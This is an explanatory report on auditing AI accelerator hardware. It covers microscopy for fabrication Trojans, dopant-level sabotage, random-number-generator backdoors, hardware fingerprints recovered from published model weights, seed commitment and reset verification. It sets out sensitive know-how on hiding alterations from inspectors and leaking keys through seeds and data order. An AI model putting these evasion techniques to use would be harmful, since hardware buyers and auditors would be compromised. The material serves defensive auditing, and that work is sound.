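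They also built a better detector, which flags a cell when its vias match another cell type's pattern clearly better than the pattern of the type named in the layout. It found all 24 replaced cells from the 2023 trial, including the three that the earlier method had missed. Counting only suspected replacements, false alarms fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm, and from six to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the software mistook bright specks for vias. The paper claims fewer false alarms at three of the four nodes, but its results table shows fewer at only two. The researchers recommend using both methods, since the older one handles bright specks better.

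The perfect score applies to replacements that the red team placed at random. A saboteur would choose swaps within the five indistinguishable pairs of cells. For these pairs, the detector can either flag every copy or miss nearly every swap. A designer could avoid the problem by leaving such cells out of the chip.

Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike at smaller nodes. This is plausible, and it matters for accelerators because they use much finer processes than 28 nm. But the evidence comes from only four cell libraries, one of them at 28 nm.

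Both detectors would also miss a change that the factory made in the same way to every copy of a cell, because they take their reference patterns from the chip under inspection. Dorschel and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the saboteur only swaps one library cell for another. An auditor could take the reference patterns from the library files instead, but the factory supplies those files.

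*EVHA* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2022) proposes building a small extra circuit, containing every type of cell, into unused space on the chip. Engineers would test each of these cells exhaustively and then use pictures of them as references. This would catch a cell with the wrong logic, but not one that computes correctly while leaking secrets through its power draw.

### Changes in the doping

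A factory can also alter a transistor without moving a via or changing a cell's outline. Factories dope silicon, adding traces of other elements to make regions that conduct mainly through negative charges (n-type) or positive ones (p-type). The arrangement of these regions determines what a transistor does.

Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, showed that changing the doping inside an inverter could fix its output at 1 without altering any metal layer, the transistor gates or the outlines of the active regions. They weakened a random number generator this way. They also changed two gates in an encryption circuit so that some combinations of inputs used more energy (for one combination, 121 femtojoules instead of 68). The circuit still computed correctly, so it passed functional tests, but its power draw revealed the secret key to anyone who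 knew how to interpret it. In this case, the exit claim fails because the fabrication claim does.

Becker and colleagues thought such changes would be very hard to detect with microscopy. The added atoms are sparse, with about one for every 242 silicon atoms in one example. But Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, found that an SEM could reveal the changes indirectly.

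Researchers polished a test chip down to the contact layer, where the lowest metal plugs meet the silicon, and imaged it with a scanning electron microscope (SEM). The SEM's beam knocks electrons out of the surface and leaves it positively charged. A contact that touches a large conducting region can draw replacement electrons from it, so it loses its charge and looks bright, while a contact that touches a small region stays charged and looks dark. The doping determines the size of the region, so at high magnification the researchers could distinguish all four combinations of doped region and surrounding silicon.

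At a magnification of 1,500, only one of the four combinations stood out. Telling all four apart took about four times that magnification, and so up to 16 times as many images. The researchers estimated that a small encryption core needs 77 images at the lower magnification, which would mean about 1,200 at the higher one. The lower magnification might still reveal some Trojans. In the altered inverter, for example, one of the changes should turn a bright contact dark.

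So changes in doping are visible in principle, but nobody appears to have shown that an auditor can find them across a modern chip. Sugawara and colleagues used a 180 nm chip with a small array of test cells. Dorschel and colleagues expect that it would be costly and difficult to get uniformly good images of this kind across a whole die. Johnson, Arnold and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Voltage Contrast for Dopant Calibration*, found that the contrast depends very strongly on the distance between the microscope's lens and the sample, which may be one reason for the difficulty. An auditor with limited time might use the method only on circuits where a few altered transistors would do the most harm, such as those that handle keys.

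### X-rays and infrared light

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so the auditor learns about the chips she will use only indirectly. X-rays and infrared light might let her inspect those chips directly.

The sharpest X-ray method is ptychography, in which a computer reconstructs a picture from many overlapping patterns of scattered X-rays. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes a three-dimensional image with a resolution of 4 nm, fine enough to show the transistors of a commercial 7 nm chip. The researchers used a synchrotron, a building-sized machine that produces very intense X-rays. Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* reports that collecting the data took 40 hours and that a brighter beam could in theory cut this to one hour.

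Those 40 hours covered a tiny piece of a chip. The instrument recorded about 14,000 resolution elements, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, each second. A slab one micrometre thick and 800 square millimetres in area, about the size of a large accelerator die, contains roughly 1.25 × 10¹⁶ cubes that are 4 nm across. Scanning it at that rate would take about 28,000 years, or about 700 years with a fortyfold speedup.

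X-ray inspection may also require altering the chip. *BeST* (2026) thinned a 40 nm microcontroller from the back before imaging one region of it at a synchrotron in Hamburg. A buyer might not want to put a thinned accelerator back into service.

Laboratory X-ray machines are more accessible than synchrotrons, but slower and less sharp. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray tomography* (2026) cites a resolution of 177 nm for one such machine, achieved on a catalyst sample rather than a chip. The researchers' own machine took about 240 hours to scan one region of a chip with an earlier detector. They introduced a new detector to speed this up, but expect synchrotrons always to be faster and have better resolution.

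Infrared light passes through silicon, so an infrared microscope can image a chip through the back of the die without removing anything. Adato and colleagues put the resolution at about 750 nm with an ordinary lens, or 100 to 150 nm with a silicon lens pressed against the chip. The narrowest wires in the 45 nm process they studied were 65 nm wide. They estimated that a fine scan of one square centimetre would take several hours to tens of days.

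To get round these limits, they proposed identifying each cell by how it reflects different wavelengths and polarisations of light, without resolving the structures inside it. At five measurements per cell, scanning a square centimetre would take minutes. They tested this only in simulation, with six types of cell, and identified almost 90 per cent correctly. On a chip with 1.5 million cells, a 10 per cent error rate would mean 150,000 misidentified cells, among which a few swaps would easily go unnoticed.

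Infrared inspection is more useful for coarse checks, such as whether a chip contains a large extra block or is a different chip altogether. Unlike SEM inspection, it can cover every chip in a delivery.

### How long an accelerator would take

An 800 mm² die has about 830 times the area of the 28 nm chip in the 2023 trial. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a density that the Paul Scherrer Institute says advanced chips now exceed, it would hold 80 billion transistors. The time to photograph one layer depends heavily on the microscope:

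| Basis | Speed | Time for one layer of 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Puschner and colleagues, achieved at 28 nm | 0.962 mm² in 36 hours | 3.4 years |
| Al Hasan and colleagues, a goal for 22 nm | 16 mm² in a day | 50 days |
| Hypothetical microscope, 5 nm pixels, ten million pixels a second | 22 mm² a day | 37 days |

Only the first row was measured, and it is optimistic for an accelerator, whose finer features need smaller pixels. Halving the pixel width quadruples the number of pixels, which would raise the time from 3.4 years to almost 14 if the microscope recorded pixels at the same rate.

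However, Puschner and colleagues did not use a microscope made for chip inspection, and faster microscopes exist, including some that scan with many beams at once. Al Hasan and colleagues also propose saving time by scanning the die coarsely first, then rescanning only the important parts at high resolution.

Human review is a bigger problem than computing. Dorschel and colleagues analysed the 28 nm images in about a day on a laptop, so 830 laptops could process an area the size of an accelerator in the same time. But at the improved detector's 28 nm rate, 800 mm² would produce about 76,000 false alarms. Checking them at a minute each would take one person about 1,260 hours, or more than seven months of full-time work.

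This covers only the layer that contains the cells. To check the wiring as well, technicians would have to work from the front and photograph a dozen or more metal layers. The upper layers have wider wires and need fewer pixels, but a mistake in polishing any layer can destroy evidence that the auditor cannot recover from the same chip.

### Memory, packages and the missing layout

The processor is only one of the dies in an accelerator's package. If the package also has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each with eight memory dies on top of a base die that controls them, that adds 54 dies. At 100 mm² each, their total area is 5,400 mm², almost seven times that of the processor. Memory cells repeat in regular arrays, which should make irregularities easier to spot, but the base dies also contain ordinary logic in which an attacker could hide a Trojan.

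Some accelerators also split the processor itself across two or more dies. The auditor then has to inspect each kind of die and the silicon or other material that connects them. Removing one die from a package may damage its neighbours, so a complete inspection could use up several packages.

She also needs a layout for every die. Puschner and colleagues could use their own layouts, but accelerator vendors treat theirs as trade secrets, and the memory usually comes from a different company, which has its own trade secrets.

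A vendor might agree to share a reduced design file instead of the full layout. The matching software needs only the position, size and type of each cell, and Puschner and colleagues published reduced files that were enough for others to repeat the comparison. Such a file would leave out the wires above the cells, so the auditor could not check them. It would still reveal a good deal about how the vendor arranged the chip.

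The auditor must also know that the layout file is genuine. Someone who can edit it after manufacture can make it match altered silicon, just as the red team edited its files to differ from unaltered silicon. Before sending the layout to the factory, the vendor could publish its cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if anyone edits the file. The hash would reveal later edits, but it would not show that the original layout was trustworthy.

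### Sampling when inspections can miss

The basic sampling rule assumes that an inspection never misses. Suppose instead that it finds an alteration with probability *d*. A randomly chosen chip is altered with probability *p*, so the chance that inspecting it exposes an alteration is *pd*. For *n* chips, with independent misses, the chance of at least one discovery becomes

*P* = 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

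With *p* at 1 per cent and *d* at 0.5, the auditor would need 598 inspections instead of 300 for a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered chip.

The auditor has to estimate *d*. The 2023 trial found three of six replaced cells at 28 nm, which suggests a *d* of 0.5, but with only six cells the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.88. Over that range, *P* for 300 chips runs from 30 to 93 per cent.

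The value of *d* depends on the alteration as well as the microscope. It may be close to 1 for a Trojan with 148 added cells and close to 0 for two swaps between indistinguishable cells. Because the saboteur chooses the alteration, the auditor can learn little about a competent opponent from an average over random changes, such as 37 out of 40.

The formula and the scanning times together show that a thorough search for rare alterations is impractical. Photographing one layer of 300 accelerator dies would take about 1,000 years on one microscope at the speed of the 2023 trial, or 41 years at the speed that Al Hasan and colleagues hope for. Photographing only a random tenth of each die would not save time. For a Trojan in one small place, this cuts *d* to at most 0.1, so the auditor would have to photograph and destroy about 3,000 chips instead of 300.

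Inspections are much more likely to find a change if the factory altered every chip. Factories print layouts onto silicon through stencils called masks, and a change to a mask appears on every chip printed from it. Altering only some of the chips this way would require a second, expensive set of masks. If every chip is altered (*p* = 1) and a complete inspection of one chip has a 50 per cent chance of finding the change (*d* = 0.5), inspecting five chips has a 97 per cent chance of finding it, as long as misses are caused by something that varies between chips, such as dust.

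The auditor can also divide the work, because every chip carries the same alteration in the same place. Forty microscopes could each photograph a different fortieth of the design on a different chip. Even at the speed of the 2023 trial, they would cover one layer of the whole design in about a month. This would destroy only 40 chips. The auditor would still miss a swap between cells that look identical.

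## Auditing random number generators

Look-alike cells are most dangerous in a circuit whose output nobody can check, such as a random number generator. If a factory alters a multiplier, someone may notice the wrong products. But a random number generator has no correct output to check against, so a sabotaged one can look exactly like a working one.

### Keys and starting values

AI developers use random numbers for two purposes, and each needs a different audit.

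One reason to audit random number generators is secrecy. Accelerators and the servers around them use keys to encrypt data and sign reports, and these keys must be hard for an attacker to guess. They are therefore generated from random bits, which an entropy source produces by measuring physical noise.

The second is variety. Training software sets the model's initial weights at random, shuffles the training data, and may use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. None of this randomness has to be secret. The software uses a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands a short starting value (the seed) into a repeatable sequence that looks random.

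An auditor can check a pseudorandom generator exactly by running the same algorithm with the same seed on a machine she trusts and comparing every number. This reproducibility also makes it possible to replay training on other hardware. The comparison doesn't show who chose the seed, so she has to find that out separately.

An auditor can't check an entropy source by comparing its output with a second machine's, because no second machine can reproduce the noise. Most processors also put a pseudorandom generator between the noise and the user, since an algorithm produces numbers faster than physical noise can be collected. This makes auditing harder, because the algorithm's output looks equally random whether its seed contained 128 unpredictable bits or none.

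### What a statistical test can detect

Statistical tests look for patterns in the generator's output. The simplest test counts the ones. In a million fair bits, the count falls within about 1,290 of 500,000 99% of the time, so a count further off suggests a fault. SP 800-22, a widely used suite from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains 15 tests, including some for long runs and recurring patterns.

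Statistical tests are good at finding a stuck wire or a biased circuit, but they can't establish that the bits are unpredictable, because that depends on what an attacker knows. For example, anyone can compute the binary digits of π, yet those digits pass the standard tests.

A saboteur can do better than π by using a cipher. Suppose the chip takes a fixed key *K* and encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with AES, the most widely used encryption standard:

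*block*(*i*) = AES*ₖ*(*i*)

Anyone who knows *K* can compute every block in advance. Without *K*, telling the blocks from noise would require a weakness in AES that cryptographers have not found in 25 years. The sequence therefore passes every practical test, present or future, that doesn't break AES, even if the test uses a terabyte of output instead of a megabyte.

In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator standardised by NIST, could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after press reports based on leaked documents suggested that the US National Security Agency had planted a backdoor. Any backdoor would have been in the algorithm itself, so a chip could have implemented the standard correctly and still been insecure.

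### What the standards ask for

Two standards require evaluators to examine the noise before an algorithm processes it: NIST's SP 800-90B, published in 2018, and AIS 31, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

SP 800-90B measures unpredictability by an attacker's best single guess. If the likeliest value of a sample has probability *p*ₘₐₓ, the sample's min-entropy in bits is

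*H* = −log₂(*p*ₘₐₓ)

A fair coin has a min-entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time has 0.74, so collecting 128 bits takes at least 174 tosses.

The vendor must describe the noise source, state how much min-entropy it should produce and why, and supply at least a million consecutive raw samples. A further 1,000 samples from each of 1,000 restarts can expose a source that begins in much the same way each time. Unless the vendor can justify treating the samples as independent and identically distributed, the evaluators apply ten estimators and use the lowest result. They can't credit the source with more entropy than the vendor claimed.

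The source also needs health tests that keep running after sale. One of them raises an alarm when a value repeats *C* times in a row, where

*C* = 1 + ⌈−log₂(*α*) / *H*⌉

Here *α* is the acceptable chance of a false alarm, and the brackets mean rounding up. If *α* is about one in a million (2⁻²⁰) and each sample has 1 bit of min-entropy, the alarm goes off at 21 identical values.

The estimators and health tests use raw data, but they are still statistical. If a saboteur replaced the noise source with AES under a key he knew, the entropy estimates would be high and the health tests would pass.

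AIS 31 makes this substitution harder. For its main classes of physical generator, it requires a stochastic model, which is a mathematical account of how the noise produces the bits. A common source is the ring oscillator, a loop of inverters whose output keeps flipping between 0 and 1. The timing of the flips varies slightly at random, the variations add up, and a slower clock samples the output. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the accumulated variation between two samples, as a fraction of one full cycle. In a simple model, an attacker who knew exactly where the loop was at the last sample could guess the next bit with a probability of at most about

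*p*ₘₐₓ ≈ ½ + (2/π)·*e*^(−2π²*σ*²)

The attacker can be right up to 79 per cent of the time if *σ* is 0.2, and up to 53 per cent if *σ* is 0.4. When timing errors are independent, *σ*² grows in proportion to the waiting time, so doubling *σ* requires waiting four times as long between samples.

A model like this gives the auditor predictions to test. If she samples faster, the bits should become more predictable by the amount in the formula, and if she changes the temperature or voltage, *σ* should change as the physics predicts. If a saboteur had replaced the noise with a cipher, the bits would not respond this way unless the saboteur had also made the cipher imitate the model.

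Both standards require trust in the vendor and the factory. Evaluators usually collect raw samples through a test mode that the vendor designed, and a chip could deliver real noise in that mode and something else to users. Certifying the design also can't rule out that a factory altered the chip later, but the noise source and the circuits that use its output are small enough to image for changes in doping.

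### Three faulty generators

Becker and colleagues used a dopant Trojan to show that a sabotaged generator can pass every test it is given. They modelled their design on the generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which stores a 128-bit key and a 128-bit counter and outputs the counter encrypted with AES. Fresh noise normally changes both. The researchers altered the doping in the registers to fix the entire key and all but 32 bits of the counter at values they chose. An attacker who knows those values has only 2³² possibilities to try, which takes about four seconds at a billion a second.

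The output passed NIST's statistical suite. The health tests also detected nothing, because they check the noise source, which the researchers had not changed. The researchers also chose constants that produced the correct signature in the built-in self-test. They demonstrated all this on their own version of the design, not on an Intel chip.

A test designed for this Trojan could have caught it. The generator can produce only 2³² different blocks, so some would recur within tens of megabytes of output, while an unmodified generator would take about 2⁶⁴ blocks to repeat one. But a saboteur who fixed only the key would defeat this test too. Anyone who knew the key could decrypt one block, read the counter and predict the next blocks until the counter again changed at random.

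In June 2020, researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and ETH Zurich disclosed CrossTalk, a vulnerability that exposed random numbers even though the numbers themselves were good. Many Intel processors passed random numbers through an undocumented buffer shared by all cores, and old values stayed there after delivery, so a program on one core could read values delivered to another. Some signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, and anyone who learns that number can work out the signing key. The researchers recovered a private key this way from a protected program on a different core.

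Researchers found CrossTalk by measuring which instructions sent requests outside their own core. Testing the generator's output or evaluating its noise source would not have revealed it. The buffer was hidden state in chips that had been on sale for years. Intel changed the processors' microcode, their internal control code, to stop the buffer from exposing the generator's output.

A cruder flaw came to light in AMD processors in 2025. The RDSEED instruction gives programs bits from the processor's entropy source and a flag that reports success or failure. In October an engineer at Meta reported that some of AMD's Zen 5 processors could return zero in more than 10 per cent of the reads they flagged as successful. A working generator would return a 32-bit zero about once in 4.3 billion reads. AMD confirmed that the flaw affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction but not the 64-bit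 form.

Counting zeros would expose this flaw, but a test on an idle machine might miss it. The engineer reproduced it by keeping the processor's memory very busy while other threads called RDSEED. The damage depends on how software uses the value. Linux mixes it with other sources of randomness, so a bad value does not by itself make its keys predictable, but a program that used the value directly could have ended up with a key of all zeros.

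All three cases concern ordinary processors. Accelerators depend on these processors too, because the host computer usually helps set up the keys that protect data sent to the accelerator. Public examinations of the entropy sources inside accelerators are much harder to find.

### Fingerprints in published weights

Pseudorandom generators can reveal what kind of chip they ran on, even without a fault or sabotage. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* that he could tell from a model's published weights what kind of chip had generated its initial values. He concluded that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group were initialised on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China.

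Training changes most weights beyond recognition, but some keep their initial values. For example, a language model's vocabulary can include entries reserved for symbols that never appear in its training data, and training may leave the weights for those entries unchanged.

The initial values come from an algorithm called Philox, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. PyTorch, the software that most developers use for training, splits the job of generating them among many parallel workers, called threads. Each worker draws its own sequence from the seed. If there are *N* workers, worker *w* puts its *k*th number at

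position = *w* + (*k* − 1)*N*

Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, gives DePue's simplified example. With 48 workers, the first worker's numbers go to positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same numbers go to positions 1, 41 and 81. The formula also shows whose numbers fill the other positions:

| Position | With 48 workers | With 40 workers |
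|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker 1, first number | Worker 1, first number |
| 41 | Worker 41, first number | Worker 1, second number |
| 49 | Worker 1, second number | Worker 9, second number |
| 97 | Worker 1, third number | Worker 17, third number |

The two arrangements are the same in the first 40 positions and differ after that, so anyone who knows the seed can use the surviving values to tell how many workers there were.

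On a GPU, that number depends on how many processing units the chip has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives 132 units for Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, and 2,048 threads per unit. Blackwell's B200 and B300 have 148 units, and its GB200 and GB300 have 152. Multiplying units by threads per unit gives 270,336 workers for Hopper and 303,104 or 311,296 for Blackwell.

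DePue did not know the seeds either, so he searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for any that reproduced the surviving values. Kasanmascheff adds that DePue then tested the settings he found on weights he had kept out of the search. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 matched 148 units, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro and Ling-3.1-flash matched 152. Earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper.

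He also tried to regenerate the values on physical chips with unmodified PyTorch. He selected 469 rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a B300 reproduced 445 of them bit for bit. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that 16 of the other 24 were highly correlated with the B300's values and that training had partly changed the remaining eight.

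The older DeepSeek-V3 served as a control. An H100, a Hopper chip, reproduced all 57,344 of the model's surviving values, but the B300 could not. The H100 also failed to reproduce the rows from V4-Flash. Changing the seed by one eliminated the matches. For Kimi K3, DePue rented a GB200, which reproduced all 13 rows he tested.

### How strong the evidence is

With six trillion attempts, some combinations will match fairly well by luck. Unemployment Labs estimates that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above the average. This seems cautious, since the largest of six trillion independent draws from a bell curve should be a little over 7. The strongest results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

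The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had said what hardware they used. One was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, for which the method counted 152 units. The model's technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training. With only 24 models tested, the error rate could still be as high as about 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The comparison also relies on the developers' announcements being true.

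The best alternative explanation is an AMD chip. DePue showed on a physical AMD MI300X that running only 148 or 152 of its 304 processing units produces the same layouts. He could rule this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips do some of the arithmetic slightly differently. Of the 377 surviving values for which the two vendors' chips give different results, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD.

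He could not make this distinction for the other five models. He considers AMD very unlikely for them, since someone would have had to configure the chips that generated the weights in the same unusual way. That argument is reasonable, but it is stronger for 148 units than for 152, because splitting an MI300X's 304 units into two equal parts would give 152.

Even if a match is certain, it identifies only the type of chip that generated the initial weights, and the developer could have trained the model on another type. A match can't show where the chip was, who owned it or whether anyone broke export rules, and Unemployment Labs states these limits. It estimated cluster sizes of about 500 to 3,000 Blackwell GPUs per training run by assuming that developers trained each model on the same type of chip that generated its initial weights.

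Later models can also inherit a fingerprint from earlier ones. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be the same model with further training, so the six models may come from only five initializations. Most of Kimi K2.7-Code's weights are Hopper-era, but a small part matches the B200 or B300.

The method needs public weights with enough surviving values. It does not always find a signature, and DePue recovered none from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A developer who wants to hide its hardware can also generate the initial weights on an ordinary processor, so the method is more convincing for models released before November 2026 than for later ones.

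As of mid-November, nobody outside DePue's group appears to have published a full replication. *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a report from the Vietnamese news site Soha, says that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs. It also says that DePue told of senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checking his results, without naming them.

Outsiders can check part of the work. In *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim*, Jones (2026) describes a public repository with selected rows and scripts for five models, including DeepSeek-V3. Soha reports that the repository does not include DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. Replication should be fairly easy because the weights are public and anyone can rent the chips.

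*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed identifying a trained language model by lasting biases from its random initialisation. This makes it more plausible that traces of the starting values survive training, but the paper used a different method and does not test DePue's conclusions about hardware.

### Choosing seeds that carry no message

The weights can reveal the chips' layout without anyone planting anything in them. Distinguishing three layouts takes less than two bits, but that leak was enough to start a dispute over export controls.

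A malicious chip could send much more if it chose the seed. A 64-bit seed can carry any 64-bit message, so four seeds could carry a 256-bit encryption key. Developers often record seeds in logs or release them so that others can repeat their work, and an accomplice with access to these records could read the message directly. DePue recovered seeds from published weights alone, but his search would not find an arbitrary 64-bit seed, because there are about three million times as many 64-bit seeds as combinations he tried.

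Letting the chip supply the initial values directly would be worse, because it could hide data in them. DeepSeek-V3 kept 57,344 of its initial values, and hiding one bit in each would leave room for 224 keys of 256 bits. If the values come from a known seed, an auditor can recompute them and check that the chip did not alter them.

Developers should therefore take seeds from outside the chip, commit to them in advance, and generate values in a way that doesn't depend on the hardware's layout. A developer who distrusts only her accelerators can write down a seed, such as 1, before training begins. DePue found the same seed in DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which suggests that DeepSeek used a fixed setting. If so, the seed could not have carried a message from the chip.

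An outside inspector may distrust the developer as well. The developer can then publish *C*, a cryptographic hash of the training code, settings and data list, before anyone knows some later public random value *B*. Everyone can compute the seed from both:

*seed* = first 64 bits of *Hash*(*C*, *B*)

*Replication Certification at Publication* (King, Xu and Yang, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for scientific studies. An archive computes the seed from the hash of the researchers' deposited files and a blockchain block, and the researchers then rerun their analysis with that seed.

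The developer must fix the files before it learns *B*. Otherwise, it could make trivial changes to them until the formula gave a seed it liked. Controlling *n* bits of the seed takes about 2ⁿ attempts, so a billion attempts would give it control of about 30 bits.

If the seed has to stay private until training ends, the developer can publish a hash of it. The developer should hash the seed together with a long secret random number, because otherwise anyone with a large enough cluster could find the seed by trying all 2⁶⁴ possibilities. With only the hash, the inspector has to trust how the developer chose the seed, unless the inspector contributes its own random number after seeing the hash.

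A whole training run needs only one seed, from which the software can derive separate seeds for the initial weights, the data order and the dropout at each step. Without such a rule, the data order alone could encode a long message, since 1,000 batches can be arranged in about 2⁸⁵²⁹ ways. Restarts also need a rule, because long training runs crash and engineers sometimes skip some data when they resume. If software on the untrusted machine can choose which data to skip, that choice can carry information.

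The software can make the values independent of the layout by computing each one from the seed and the value's position in the table, rather than from the worker that fills that position. The table is then the same whether 40 or 48 workers fill it. Philox suits this well because it can produce the number for any position without first producing the earlier ones.

The software must also fix the arithmetic that turns Philox's whole numbers into weights. Otherwise, different vendors' chips could still produce slightly different results, as they did for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Jones cites PyTorch's warning that the same seed may give different results on different platforms or versions. The developer should therefore commit to the exact software as well as the seed. It could also generate the initial weights once on a machine that the auditor trusts and publish their hash.

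None of this works for keys, which have to be secret. For a key that the host computer uses, the developer can hash together random values from several independent devices. An attacker can't predict the result as long as at least one of the values is unpredictable to them and the distrusted devices can't see the other values before contributing their own.

A key that belongs to the accelerator itself is harder to secure. Anyone who generates it outside the chip can keep a copy, as Flashbots warned. If the chip generates it, the buyer depends on an entropy source that no test of its output can certify.

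## Proving that reset clears the design's state

An auditor who has the RTL can try to prove that the design carries nothing across reset, because that claim is exact enough, even though she can't say what a random number generator should output next.

### What a reset leaves behind

A chip keeps much of its working state in flip-flops, circuits that each hold one bit and can take a new value on every clock tick. A register is a group of flip-flops. Some flip-flops connect to a reset wire, and a signal on that wire forces them to a fixed value, usually 0.

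Many flip-flops aren't connected to the reset wire. *Kronos* (Moroze, 2021), a thesis on proving that resets leak nothing, explains that running the wire to every register takes up silicon and isn't necessary for the chip to work. Suppose a 512-bit register holds data and one "valid" bit records whether the data is current. Designers can reset only the valid bit, because the rest of the circuit should ignore the data until something new arrives, but the old 512 bits stay in the register. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, reports that designers trim reset wiring aggressively to save power and area. Large memories usually have no reset, so software or a dedicated circuit has to overwrite them row by row.

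Processor standards allow data to survive a reset. *Notary* (Athalye, Belay and colleagues, 2019) points out that the specification for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, leaves most registers visible to programs undefined after a reset. A processor can therefore meet the specification and still expose one program's data to the next. Briefly cutting the power does not reliably erase data either. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers recovered images from SRAM, the type of memory used in caches, after several minutes without power.

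A modern chip also has many resets. *Addressing the Challenges of Reset* lists several sources, including power-on, software, debugging tools and watchdog timers, which restart a chip that has stopped responding. Semiconductor Engineering's *Requirements For Exhaustive SoC Reset Domain Crossing Checks* reports that many chips have 40 to 50 separately reset regions and some have 150. Designers sometimes want data to survive a reset. In a warm reset, which software requests while the power stays on, system memory and some security blocks keep their values, according to *Achieving Faster Reset Verification Closure with Intelligent Reset Domain Crossings Detection*.

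Different parts of a chip may run on different clocks, too. A USB connection, for example, typically needs a 48 MHz clock whatever the processor's speed. Start-up code can count the ticks of its own clock, but that count doesn't give the exact number of ticks another part has received in the meantime.

Designers also save power by stopping the clock to idle blocks or switching the blocks off. A block that resets only on a clock tick misses the reset if its clock is stopped. A block without power misses anything the start-up code writes to it, and may later power up with uncleared contents. *Multi Domain Verification When Clock Power and Reset Domains Collide* describes designs with hundreds of clocks and thousands of signals that switch them on and off, and warns that their interactions are hard to predict.

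### Comparing two copies

A reset wire rarely clears all of a chip's state, so engineers usually add start-up code that overwrites the rest. They then try to prove that, once this code has run, no register or memory cell depends on any value held before the reset. Athalye and colleagues call this property deterministic start.

Let *s* and *s′* be any two complete states of the design. Let *Reset* be the effect of the reset signal, and *Run*ₙ the effect of the next *n* clock ticks, with fixed inputs, while the start-up code runs. The property is:

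for all *s* and *s′*: *Run*ₙ(*Reset*(*s*)) = *Run*ₙ(*Reset*(*s′*))

In other words, two copies of the chip that start in different states must end in the same state. A digital circuit's next state depends only on its present state and its inputs, so the copies then stay identical as long as they receive the same inputs. Deterministic start therefore implies noninterference.

A toy circuit multiplies numbers by a stored weight and adds up the results. It has four registers: the weight *w*, the latest number *x*, the running total *t* and a count *n* of the numbers multiplied so far. The command "load *v*" stores *v* in *w*. The command "multiply *v*" stores *v* in *x*, adds *w* × *v* to *t* and adds 1 to *n*. The circuit outputs *t*. The designers gave *x*, *t* and *n* a reset, but not *w*.

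| Step | Copy A (*w*, *x*, *t*, *n*) | Copy B (*w*, *x*, *t*, *n*) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reset | 3, 8, 24, 1 | 5, 2, 40, 3 |
| After reset | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0 |
| Then "multiply 2" | 3, 2, **6**, 1 | 5, 2, **10**, 1 |

The next user of copy A sends a 2, reads a 6 and learns that the previous user's weight was 3. The designers can fix this by adding start-up code that sends "load 0" before anyone else gets the chip. Both copies then hold four zeros, so they give the same output when the next user sends a 2.

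Two runs test only the starting values they use, so engineers replace the numbers with symbols. If the copies start with weights *w*ᴀ and *w*ʙ, the totals after "multiply *v*" are *w*ᴀ*v* and *w*ʙ*v*. The engineers then use a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a formula or shows that none exist, to look for values that make the copies differ. It might return 3 and 5 before the repair, but afterward it shows that no such values exist. If each register has 8 bits, that result covers all 2⁶⁴ pairs of starting states.

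### Notary's small processor

Athalye and colleagues applied this method to a device for approving sensitive operations, such as Bitcoin payments. The device runs small programs by different developers on the same chip, one at a time, and resets the chip between programs so that none can read another's keys. The verified design has a simple RISC-V processor called PicoRV32, 128 KB of memory and a few input and output circuits. Moroze counts about 1,300 flip-flops in the design.

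The researchers wrote the start-up code step by step, using the solver to find what still needed clearing. They began with the reset signal alone, and the solver found old data in the program-visible registers, the instruction decoder and an input-output circuit. They added instructions to clear the registers, which also cleared the decoder. The solver then found old data in the memory-write circuitry, which no program can read directly, so they added a dummy write to flush it. The proof succeeded after they also cleared the input-output circuit and the main memory. The final code has 58 instructions and takes 180,342 clock cycles, or 3.6 milliseconds.

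Some designs have state that no start-up code can clear. The paper's example is a lifetime counter that software can read but not write, and that keeps its value during reset. The hidden job counter that flips an output bit after 1,000 jobs would have the same problem.

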